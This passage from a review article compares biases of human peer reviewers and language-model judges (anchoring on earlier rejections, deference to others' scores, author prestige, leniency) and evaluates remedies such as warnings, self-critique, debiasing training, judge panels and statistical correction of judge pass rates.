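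However, the trial could easily have missed anchoring in the overall score. Liu and colleagues planned it to detect a gap of 0.25 points, but the scores varied more than they expected. With that much variation and 54 people per group, the standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 points. The frozen figure initially lowered overall scores by only 0.52 points, so even if nobody had revised an overall score, the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the anchoring.

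The evaluation score is more informative. After the correction, the 95% interval for A runs from 0.38 to 0.59, which excludes the earlier 0.64. Reviewers clearly adjusted this score, on average fully. For the overall score, they closed about three quarters of the gap, but the interval (0.40 to 0.61) is compatible with anything from full adjustment to none.

Anchoring may also depend on confidence. The 41 more confident reviewers in each group averaged 6.00 after the correction. Among the 13 less confident ones, the experimental group averaged 5.62 and the control group 6.15. That subgroup is too small to support a conclusion, though Owusu and Feldman found a similar pattern in language models.

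At a real conference, a reviewer has defended the first score in writing, in front of colleagues, and may be reluctant to back down. The trial deliberately excluded this pressure, so it is better evidence of whether reviewers can update a score than of whether they would do so at a real conference.

### Learning that another conference rejected the paper

Some conferences ask authors to declare earlier rejections, partly to save reviewers work. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested whether this information lowers scores. Their participants were master's students, PhD students and recent graduates of leading US universities. To recruit them, the researchers offered those who wrote good reviews a place as ICML 2020 reviewers. Each participant reviewed one of 19 unpublished machine-learning papers.

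The first page of every paper had a short checklist stating that the authors had submitted their code. For 65 of the 133 reviewers, the checklist also stated that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The reviewers of each paper were randomly assigned to see the checklist with or without this extra line.

Reviewers who saw it gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they gave 0.46 points less for quality, 0.44 less for clarity and 0.36 less for significance. The drop of 0.21 for originality could be due to chance. They were as confident in their scores as the other reviewers.

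Stelmakh and colleagues warn that this interval may be inaccurate because each paper had only a few reviewers in each group. Their significance test, which remains valid with small samples, gave p = 0.036 for the overall score. That p-value corresponds to a wider interval, about 0.05 to 1.5 points, so the penalty probably exists but its size is very uncertain.

A sensible reviewer might mark a rejected paper down a little, since a rejection is evidence. The NeurIPS experiments suggest how much. Suppose a conference accepts the top 26% of papers, and two committees' average ratings correlate at 0.58. Rejected papers then average 0.44 standard deviations below the mean in the ratings of the committee that rejected them. In a second committee's ratings they average

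0.58 × 0.44 = 0.26

standard deviations below. Committee averages at these conferences have a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 1.3 points, so the rejection justifies a deduction of about 0.3 points from someone who has not read the paper, and less from someone who has. The observed penalty is more than twice that, although the trial can't exclude a penalty as small as 0.3.

The participants were novices, but when Stelmakh and colleagues invited 52 of them to review for ICML, area chairs rated their reviews slightly better than average. More senior reviewers might still react differently.

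Anchoring is only one possible cause. Novices may instead have deferred to reviewers they assumed were more experienced, or expected a weak paper and looked harder for faults. The experiments that give a model a failing prior score have the same ambiguity.

### Seeing what other reviewers think

For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members from seven US medical schools to review 47 research proposals and give each an overall score from 1 to 8. The researchers then showed most reviewers an invented range of scores, such as 2 to 5, and said it came from other anonymous reviewers. The range was always entirely above or below the reviewer's own score.

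Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these reviews. All but one of the changes went towards the invented scores, and 87% were by a single point. Counting the reviews with no change, scores moved by about half a point on average. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers saw only their own score again and never changed it.

When a reviewer's first score was in the middle of the scale, the invented scores were randomly higher or lower, and the direction made no difference to how often reviewers changed their own. At the ends of the scale, the invented scores could differ in only one direction. Reviewers lowered 64% of the very good scores but raised only 24% of the very bad ones, so a proposal that divides opinion loses more than it gains when reviewers see each other's scores. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers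 changed theirs about 24 points less often than others.

The reviewers may have been right to change their scores. Disagreement from several colleagues is good evidence, and the reviewers had no way of knowing that these colleagues did not exist. Teplitskiy says in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* that it is generally good to take other opinions into account. Reviewers left their scores unchanged in more than half of the cases, so if the goal was accuracy, they were probably giving others' opinions too little weight.

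Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which 27% of reviewers updated their reviews after a language model gave them feedback.

In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion has extra influence. They used 1,544 papers submitted to ICML 2020 whose reviewers disagreed, most of them chosen to be near the borderline. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the other 789, they reversed the order.

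The requests worked, as the people who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the positive-first group and 2.76 in the negative-first group. If the opening speaker swayed the others, ICML should have accepted more papers from the positive-first group. It accepted 21% of the positive-first papers and 25% of the negative-first ones (p = 0.122). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the negative-first papers to 1 point in favour of the positive-first ones, so any herding towards the opening speaker's view was probably small.

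Scores converged during these discussions by about the same amount in both groups. The opening speakers moved towards the average of the initial scores, and the other reviewers shifted far enough in the opposite direction to leave the mean unchanged. Everyone had already written a review and could read the other reviews, so the opening message may have added little.

Reviewers' scores can converge without getting better. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an older study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between different pairs. A language-model judge that sees an earlier score can produce the same misleading agreement.

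### A famous author's name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect in any of these trials. Two of the researchers, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written a finance paper together. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was starting his career and had 42. Both worked at Chapman University. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each copy of the manuscript named Smith, Inoua or no author.

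In the main comparison, the invitation itself named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to review.

| Author named on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| Nobody | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Smith's name also raised the ratings for whether the data supported the conclusions, which a reviewer can check in the text. The same two people had written every copy, so although a laureate's name is arguably evidence of quality, a reviewer who relied on one name was judging the paper without accounting for the other author.

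When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and the difference from anonymous review was no longer significant. His disadvantage might therefore be smaller at a journal that names authors in its invitations.

All of this concerns one paper and one very famous author. Trials of bias toward institutions have given mixed results. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found only weak evidence of bias. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment at the WSDM conference on web research that found strong biases in favour of famous authors and institutions. The conference then began hiding authors' names from reviewers.

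### Setting people beside models

The table matches each fault with the nearest evidence on models from earlier sections.

| Fault | Human reviewers | Language-model judges | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on one's own score | None found, but the trial could have missed it in the overall score | Judges often reversed a verdict when challenged; no comparison with a fresh judge | No |
| Anchoring on an earlier rejection or low score | 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale | 0.01 to 0.71 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5 | Similar |
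| Anchoring on other people's opinions | Scores changed in 47% of reviews, usually by one point out of eight | A guide score had a modest pull; an expert's false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts | Partly |
| Irrelevant detail | Not tested in these trials | One irrelevant sentence changed many pairwise verdicts | No |
| Prestige | Very large effect of a laureate's name; mixed results for institutions | Small or undetectable effects of institutions | Only roughly, for institutions |
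| Leniency | Human ratings are the yardstick | From about half a point below human ratings to more than three points above | Yes: same papers and scale |

The bias that people and models most clearly share is marking work down after learning of an earlier failure. The resubmission trial and the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues are the closest match. In both, the work stayed the same, a short note reported a bad result, and the note held no information about the particular text. Dividing each drop by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison:

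| Who judged | Drop as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 14.1% |
| Novice human reviewers | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2% |
| Average of the eight models | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% |

The human figure is in the upper part of the models' range, so this comparison gives no reason to think that people are less influenced by an earlier verdict than the models are. The comparison is loose, though, because people read whole research papers and learned only that a conference had rejected the papers, while the models read short texts and saw a number, an attempt count and a note about revision. Even the narrower estimate of the interval for the human figure, 2.7% to 14.4%, covers most of the models' results.

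Experiments on models are also much more sensitive than trials on people. A researcher can have a model score the same text thousands of times, but can get only one first-reading score of a paper from each person. The average drop in the models is about 0.44 points on a 10-point scale. To detect a shift of that size in people whose scores vary as much as in the trial with the frozen figure, a researcher would need about 180 reviewers per group. Many effects reported in models would be too small to detect in a typical human trial, so a null result in people and a small positive one in models don't show that the models are worse.

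People and models both respond to other reviewers' opinions, but the results can't be compared directly. A medical professor who lowers a score from 6 to 5 on hearing that others disagree has made a small adjustment, while a model judge that counts all 200 rows of data, finds them correct and then fails the work because an expert supposedly said so has abandoned its own conclusion. Reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' trial couldn't check the right answer, so we can't tell from the trial whether people would do the same.

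The available figures show a larger effect of prestige on people than on models, but the laureate trial used a far stronger cue than the experiments on models. It is fairer to compare Howell and colleagues' test of university names with the survey by Nielsen and colleagues, and both found little effect. Howell and colleagues' model also recommended rejection for only 6.7% of papers, so no name could have lowered that rate by more than 6.7 percentage points. Human reviewers in the finance trial recommended rejection 48.2% of the time when no name was given.

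A judge may also ignore who wrote a paper because it hardly responds to anything. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that author identity had a minimal effect on models' reviews, but that the models also inflated their scores, failed to detect errors and described figures they had not been given. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

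Many models are more lenient than people when both rate the same papers, but the results of Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 show that not all are. Fichtl and colleagues, whose three models all rated papers much more generously than people did, also searched the reviews for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution". They found such phrases in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama 4 Scout, 21 of 50 by Qwen3-VL-235B, 16 of 50 by GPT-5 and 44 of 192 by people. GPT-5's wording was only a little warmer than that of the human reviewers, although its ratings were 2.5 points higher.

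The models are most lenient toward weak papers. If Boudreau is right, human review is most dependable at filtering out unacceptable work, which is the task these models do worst.

Outside reviewing, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people and models on the same moral dilemmas. The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. In a second study, with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not, so rewording a question could change which action those models endorsed. Kapetanovic and colleagues summarize the difference as a 45% shift in the models' responses and a 5% shift in people's.

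These were decisions about what someone should do, not ratings of work against a rubric, so they are a doubtful guide to judging. A general tendency to say "no" would make judges too strict, but most of the judges that checked programming feedback accepted nearly everything. The results do suggest a simple way to test a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, by asking it both whether an answer is correct and whether it is wrong and checking that the replies are consistent.

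Two faults can't yet be compared between human reviewers and models. For irrelevant detail, the nearest human evidence here is Mahoney's 1977 experiment, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe. Reviewers read manuscripts with identical methods but opposite results, and were harsher when the results contradicted their own views. The direction of a result doesn't indicate the quality of the method, but it is a much more meaningful cue than an irrelevant sentence about pasta.

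Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers anchor on their own scores, and their trial included a control group that saw the corrected paper from the start. The model experiments on this kind of anchoring lack such a group, but the same design would work on a language-model judge. One copy of the judge would score a faulty version, see the correction in the same conversation and score again, while a fresh copy would score only the corrected version. If the revised scores were lower on average than the fresh copy's, the judge would be anchoring on its own first score.

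## Trials of remedies

An operator who finds one of these faults in a judge can remove the material that causes it, change the instructions, retrain the judge, combine several judges, or keep the verdicts and correct their average. The evidence on each remedy comes from a few models and tasks.

### Removing the material

A judge can't anchor on a score it never sees, and Kapetanovic and colleagues call leaving out irrelevant metadata the direct safeguard where the workflow allows it. They did not test this separately, but there was little need to, because it returns the judge to the condition without metadata. Leaving out author names, dates and notes about what depends on the verdict works the same way.

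Some workflows need the material. For example, a judge checking whether a new draft fixes an old draft's faults must be given a description of those faults. The operator could pass on the earlier comments without the score, but a long list of complaints might also lower the new score, and none of the studies here tested this. Other material is part of the work being judged. Removing an answer's confident tone, for example, would mean rewriting the answer.

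In a pairwise comparison, one answer has to come first, but the operator can run both orders and average the results, so that a bonus for either position cancels out. Averaging over several rubric orders works in a similar way.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

If a prior score has to stay in the prompt, the easiest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore it. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on the summary about relativity. They also tried telling the model to analyse each criterion separately before giving a score. They ran each version of the prompt 100 times without metadata and 400 times with a prior score.

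| Prompt | Mean score without metadata | Mean score with a prior score | Change | Rise in score per extra point of prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither instruction reduced the drop. Step-by-step reasoning made it larger by raising the score without metadata, while the score with metadata stayed almost the same. With the warning, GPT-4.1 no longer responded to the size of the prior score, but including one still lowered the summary's score by 0.46 points. An operator who tested the warning only by comparing low and high prior scores would have concluded that it worked. These results come from a single text, and other texts might give different ones.

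The warning worked better on the compliance data. The table covers the 219 items that the older classifier had labelled correctly. For these items, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead.

| Prompt | Accuracy without a label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Correct verdicts that switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
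| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

With the warning, the average loss of accuracy disappeared (95% interval for the change −5.0 to +4.6 percentage points), but individual verdicts still changed. Seven correct verdicts switched to the wrong label, and at least seven wrong ones must have become correct, because the number of correct verdicts stayed at 163. On the 222 items that the classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 with the warning corrected 29.7% when it saw no label and 22.5% when it saw the wrong one. The wrong label therefore still prevented about a quarter of the corrections, compared with almost half under the standard prompt.

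In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from three newer judges and seven biases. They compared self-critique, in which the judge checks its own verdict for a named bias and then decides again, with a warning that named the bias. In their authority test, only the wrong answer in each pair cited invented studies or institutions. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer.

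| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Across all seven biases, self-critique improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias. The warning improved them in 13 and made them worse in 7, always by less than two points. When Claude only had to consider whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, without being told which bias to look for, the gains from self-critique were similar for position and emotional tone but much smaller for length and authority.

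Claude's self-critiques on authority typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique fixed 28 of Claude's 106 wrong verdicts, while the warning fixed 62.

These gains may overstate the benefit. In the tests of authority, confident wording and formatting, the more impressive answer was always the wrong one, so a judge could do well by distrusting every citation, even though good answers often cite sources too.

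Warnings helped on the factual pairs and the compliance labels but not on the graded summary. Perhaps a judge can discount a misleading cue only when it has something else to base its judgment on, such as a fact it can check. With only one graded text, this is little more than a guess.

### Demanding stricter ratings

An operator can also try to reduce inflation by asking for lower scores. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate their ICLR 2023 papers under three prompts. Their original prompt included a reference paper for each rating, and a second prompt left the reference papers out. The third, the "tough evaluator" prompt, told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a leading conference's committee and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. The last two rows follow from the published percentages.

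| Rating | No reference papers | Reference papers | Tough evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Mean rating | 7.27 | 6.76 | 5.80 |
| Share rated 6 or higher | 97% | 82% | 80% |

The tough prompt still recommended accepting too many papers, although its mean rating of 5.80 was close to 5.70, the average human rating for the ICLR and NeurIPS papers together. It gave 80% of the 991 papers a 6 or higher, which recommends acceptance. The prompt with references did so for only slightly more papers. The conference had accepted 491 of the 991, so the tough prompt must have recommended accepting at least about 300 of the 500 rejected papers.

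A prompt improves discrimination only if it separates good papers from weak ones more clearly. Lowering scores doesn't necessarily do that, since subtracting two points from every rating would leave the ranking of the papers unchanged. The distributions above don't show whether either prompt improved discrimination.

With the tough prompt, two randomly chosen papers would get the same rating 56% of the time, compared with 38% when the model had reference papers, so its ratings distinguished between papers less often. Telling a reviewer what to check seems more promising than telling it to be harsh, given how much the detailed prompt of Zubeldia and colleagues helped GPT-5.5 on machine-learning papers.

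### Training the judge

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Each training question had two options and a claim such as "90% of people choose X". The claim was right exactly half the time, so a model that followed it would do no better than a coin toss. The rewards worked as follows:

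- A correct answer always earned a reward.
- When the claim was false, a correct answer earned a bonus and following the claim brought a penalty.
- When the claim was true, a correct answer earned no bonus and a wrong one brought a penalty.

The even split mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on false claims, it learned to go against the majority. The share of answers that stayed the same after a false claim rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but after a true claim the share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. A warning tested only on misleading citations could similarly lead a model to discount accurate ones, and the test would not show it.

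The table shows how the balanced training affected Qwen3-4B on new subjects. Training included only majority claims, so the last three rows test cues that were absent from it.

| Cue | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers unchanged by the cue, before | Answers unchanged by the cue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 84.4% | | |
| False majority claim | 70.1% | 83.3% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
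| False expert claim | 73.1% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Distractor favouring the wrong option | 45.9% | 85.0% | 40.6% | 79.7% |
| Correct option placed second | 47.7% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 36.4% |

Training also made the model better at answering the questions, so the drop in accuracy from each cue is a fairer measure. A false majority claim lowered accuracy by 6.9 points before training and 1.1 after. A false expert claim lowered it by 3.9 points before and 8.8 after, so resistance to majorities did not clearly carry over to experts, although expert claims changed the model's answers less often than before. Training didn't help when the correct option came second.

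The largest gain is on distractors, but it is doubtful. The study reports the same figures before training for validation and test, although the questions were different, which suggests a copying error. On two other benchmarks, the share of answers that distractors left unchanged rose by only 0.3 and 4.3 points. It rose by 20 points for a small Llama model, so some of the transfer is probably real, but its size is unclear.

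The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. This mostly taught it to talk about thinking independently. In a sample of 50 of its reasoning traces, 89% contained phrases about independent thinking, but only 12% applied any knowledge of the subject. After reinforcement learning, 72% contained such phrases and 87% applied knowledge of the subject.

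None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters, and all the tests were multiple-choice. The study didn't test anchoring, so we don't know whether this training would help a judge ignore a prior score.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges on pairs in which the rejected answer had an irrelevant feature, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. They report less bias across 12 types and little loss of general accuracy. Because they put the features in the rejected answers, their judges may have learned to penalize these features instead of ignoring them.

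### Combining judges

Averaging several judges reduces random error, but only to the extent that the judges make different errors. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance s², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the mean = [n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

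As n grows, the last term approaches zero but r × s² remains. The table gives the variance of the mean as a share of one judge's variance.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 59% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.49 | 66% | 55% | 49% |

The last row uses the correlation of 0.49 that Baumann and colleagues found between two AI reviewers' ratings. It assumes that the reviewers' errors are equally correlated, which may not hold, since two reviewers can also agree because both are right. With that correlation, a panel of three judges has 66% of the error variance of a single judge, and no panel can get below 49%.

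Adding judges doesn't reduce an upward shift that they all share. If every judge rates papers one point too high, the average is also one point too high, and a larger panel only narrows the confidence interval around that wrong value.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlations directly. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items in a test had labels from 100 people, and a judge made an error when it disagreed with their majority. The mean correlation on the main dataset was 0.39, which gives

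effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)r] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

This is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance, so it restates the formula above. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset (71.8% accuracy against 72.0%) and beat it on the other three by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But an operator needs labelled data to know which judge is best, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad one.

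Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 between families. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Some of the shared errors may have occurred on items where people also disagreed, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of independent judges was only 2.7.

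Jain and colleagues addressed shared leniency by changing the voting rule. Under their minority veto, a comment on a student's program counts as invalid if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. This raised the true negative rate from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a true positive rate of 95.5%. Across six models with human labels, the veto's largest error in estimating the share of valid comments was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting and 17.6 for the worst single judge. The 2.8 and 4.8 figures come from data in which the researchers had repaired many missing labels. Without the repairs, the error for majority voting was 14.8 points, while the veto's hardly changed.

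The veto still passes 69% of the bad comments. Its estimates were close because more than 90% of the comments were valid, so there were few bad ones to pass. If it passed valid and bad comments at the same rates in a set where only 60% were valid, it would pass 85% of that set. The threshold of four also came from human-labelled data, and a different task might need a different threshold.

### Correcting the pass rate

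Solving the earlier pass-rate formula for p, the true share of good work, corrects the average without changing the judge:

p = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

where q is the share of work that the judge passes. Suppose that a judge passes 87.6% of the work and its true positive rate is 0.96. If its true negative rate is 0.25, then

p = (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 60%

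If the true negative rate is 0.20 instead, p is 0.076 / 0.16 = 47.5%. A five-point difference in the true negative rate therefore changes p by more than twelve points. If the judge rejected 25 of 100 bad pieces in a labelled sample, the 95% interval for its true negative rate would run from about 0.18 to 0.34, and p could be from 40% to 72%.

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine it with a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty in the two rates. If the judge scores n items, and people have labelled m₁ good and m₀ bad ones for the calibration sample, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

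[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR + TNR − 1)²

In the example with a true negative rate of 0.25, if there are 100 labelled items of each kind and n is very large, the standard error is about 0.10, so the estimate is 60% plus or minus roughly 20 points. If people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen items and the operator had ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points. Using a weak judge can therefore give a less precise estimate than using human labels alone.

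Lee and colleagues calculated that, if the judge's two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case, where half of the work is good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

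With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for each of six models. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, so they were not very useful for separating similar models.

Comparing two models is riskier because the judge may have different error rates on each model's answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

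| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw pass rates pointed to the wrong winner, and the correction with shared rates made the mistake worse. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

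estimate = share of good work in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all items − its pass rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mainly on the human labels. Here the estimate gave the correct winner but overstated the lead, and its interval missed the true value. Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the share of good work in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set. Their own correction avoids that problem but requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR + TNR − 1 for each model, and making a weaker claim when this value is low or differs between models.

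*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) gives a milder example with separate error rates. The correction reduced a measured difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. The difference was 7.0 points in the ratings of the study's primary rater, itself a language model, so the corrected figure was only slightly closer to that than the raw figure was. The paper concludes that 48 labelled items per condition are too few for a precise corrected result.

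Jain and colleagues had 14 judges each assess feedback from 14 models, which gave 196 pass rates. They then used a regression to estimate each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that best fit the pass rates while staying close to the human labels for some of the models. With no labelled models, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. With one, the regression matched the best voting method, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

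The regression's 1.2 points is an average over six tests, each on one labelled model after calibration on the other five, whereas the veto's 2.8 points was its worst result on any of the six. The models were also much alike, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their comments valid. Predicting each model's share from the average of the other five, without any judge, would have given a mean error of 2.3 points. The regression does better than that, but it assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model's work, which was not true of Fiedler's judges in biology.
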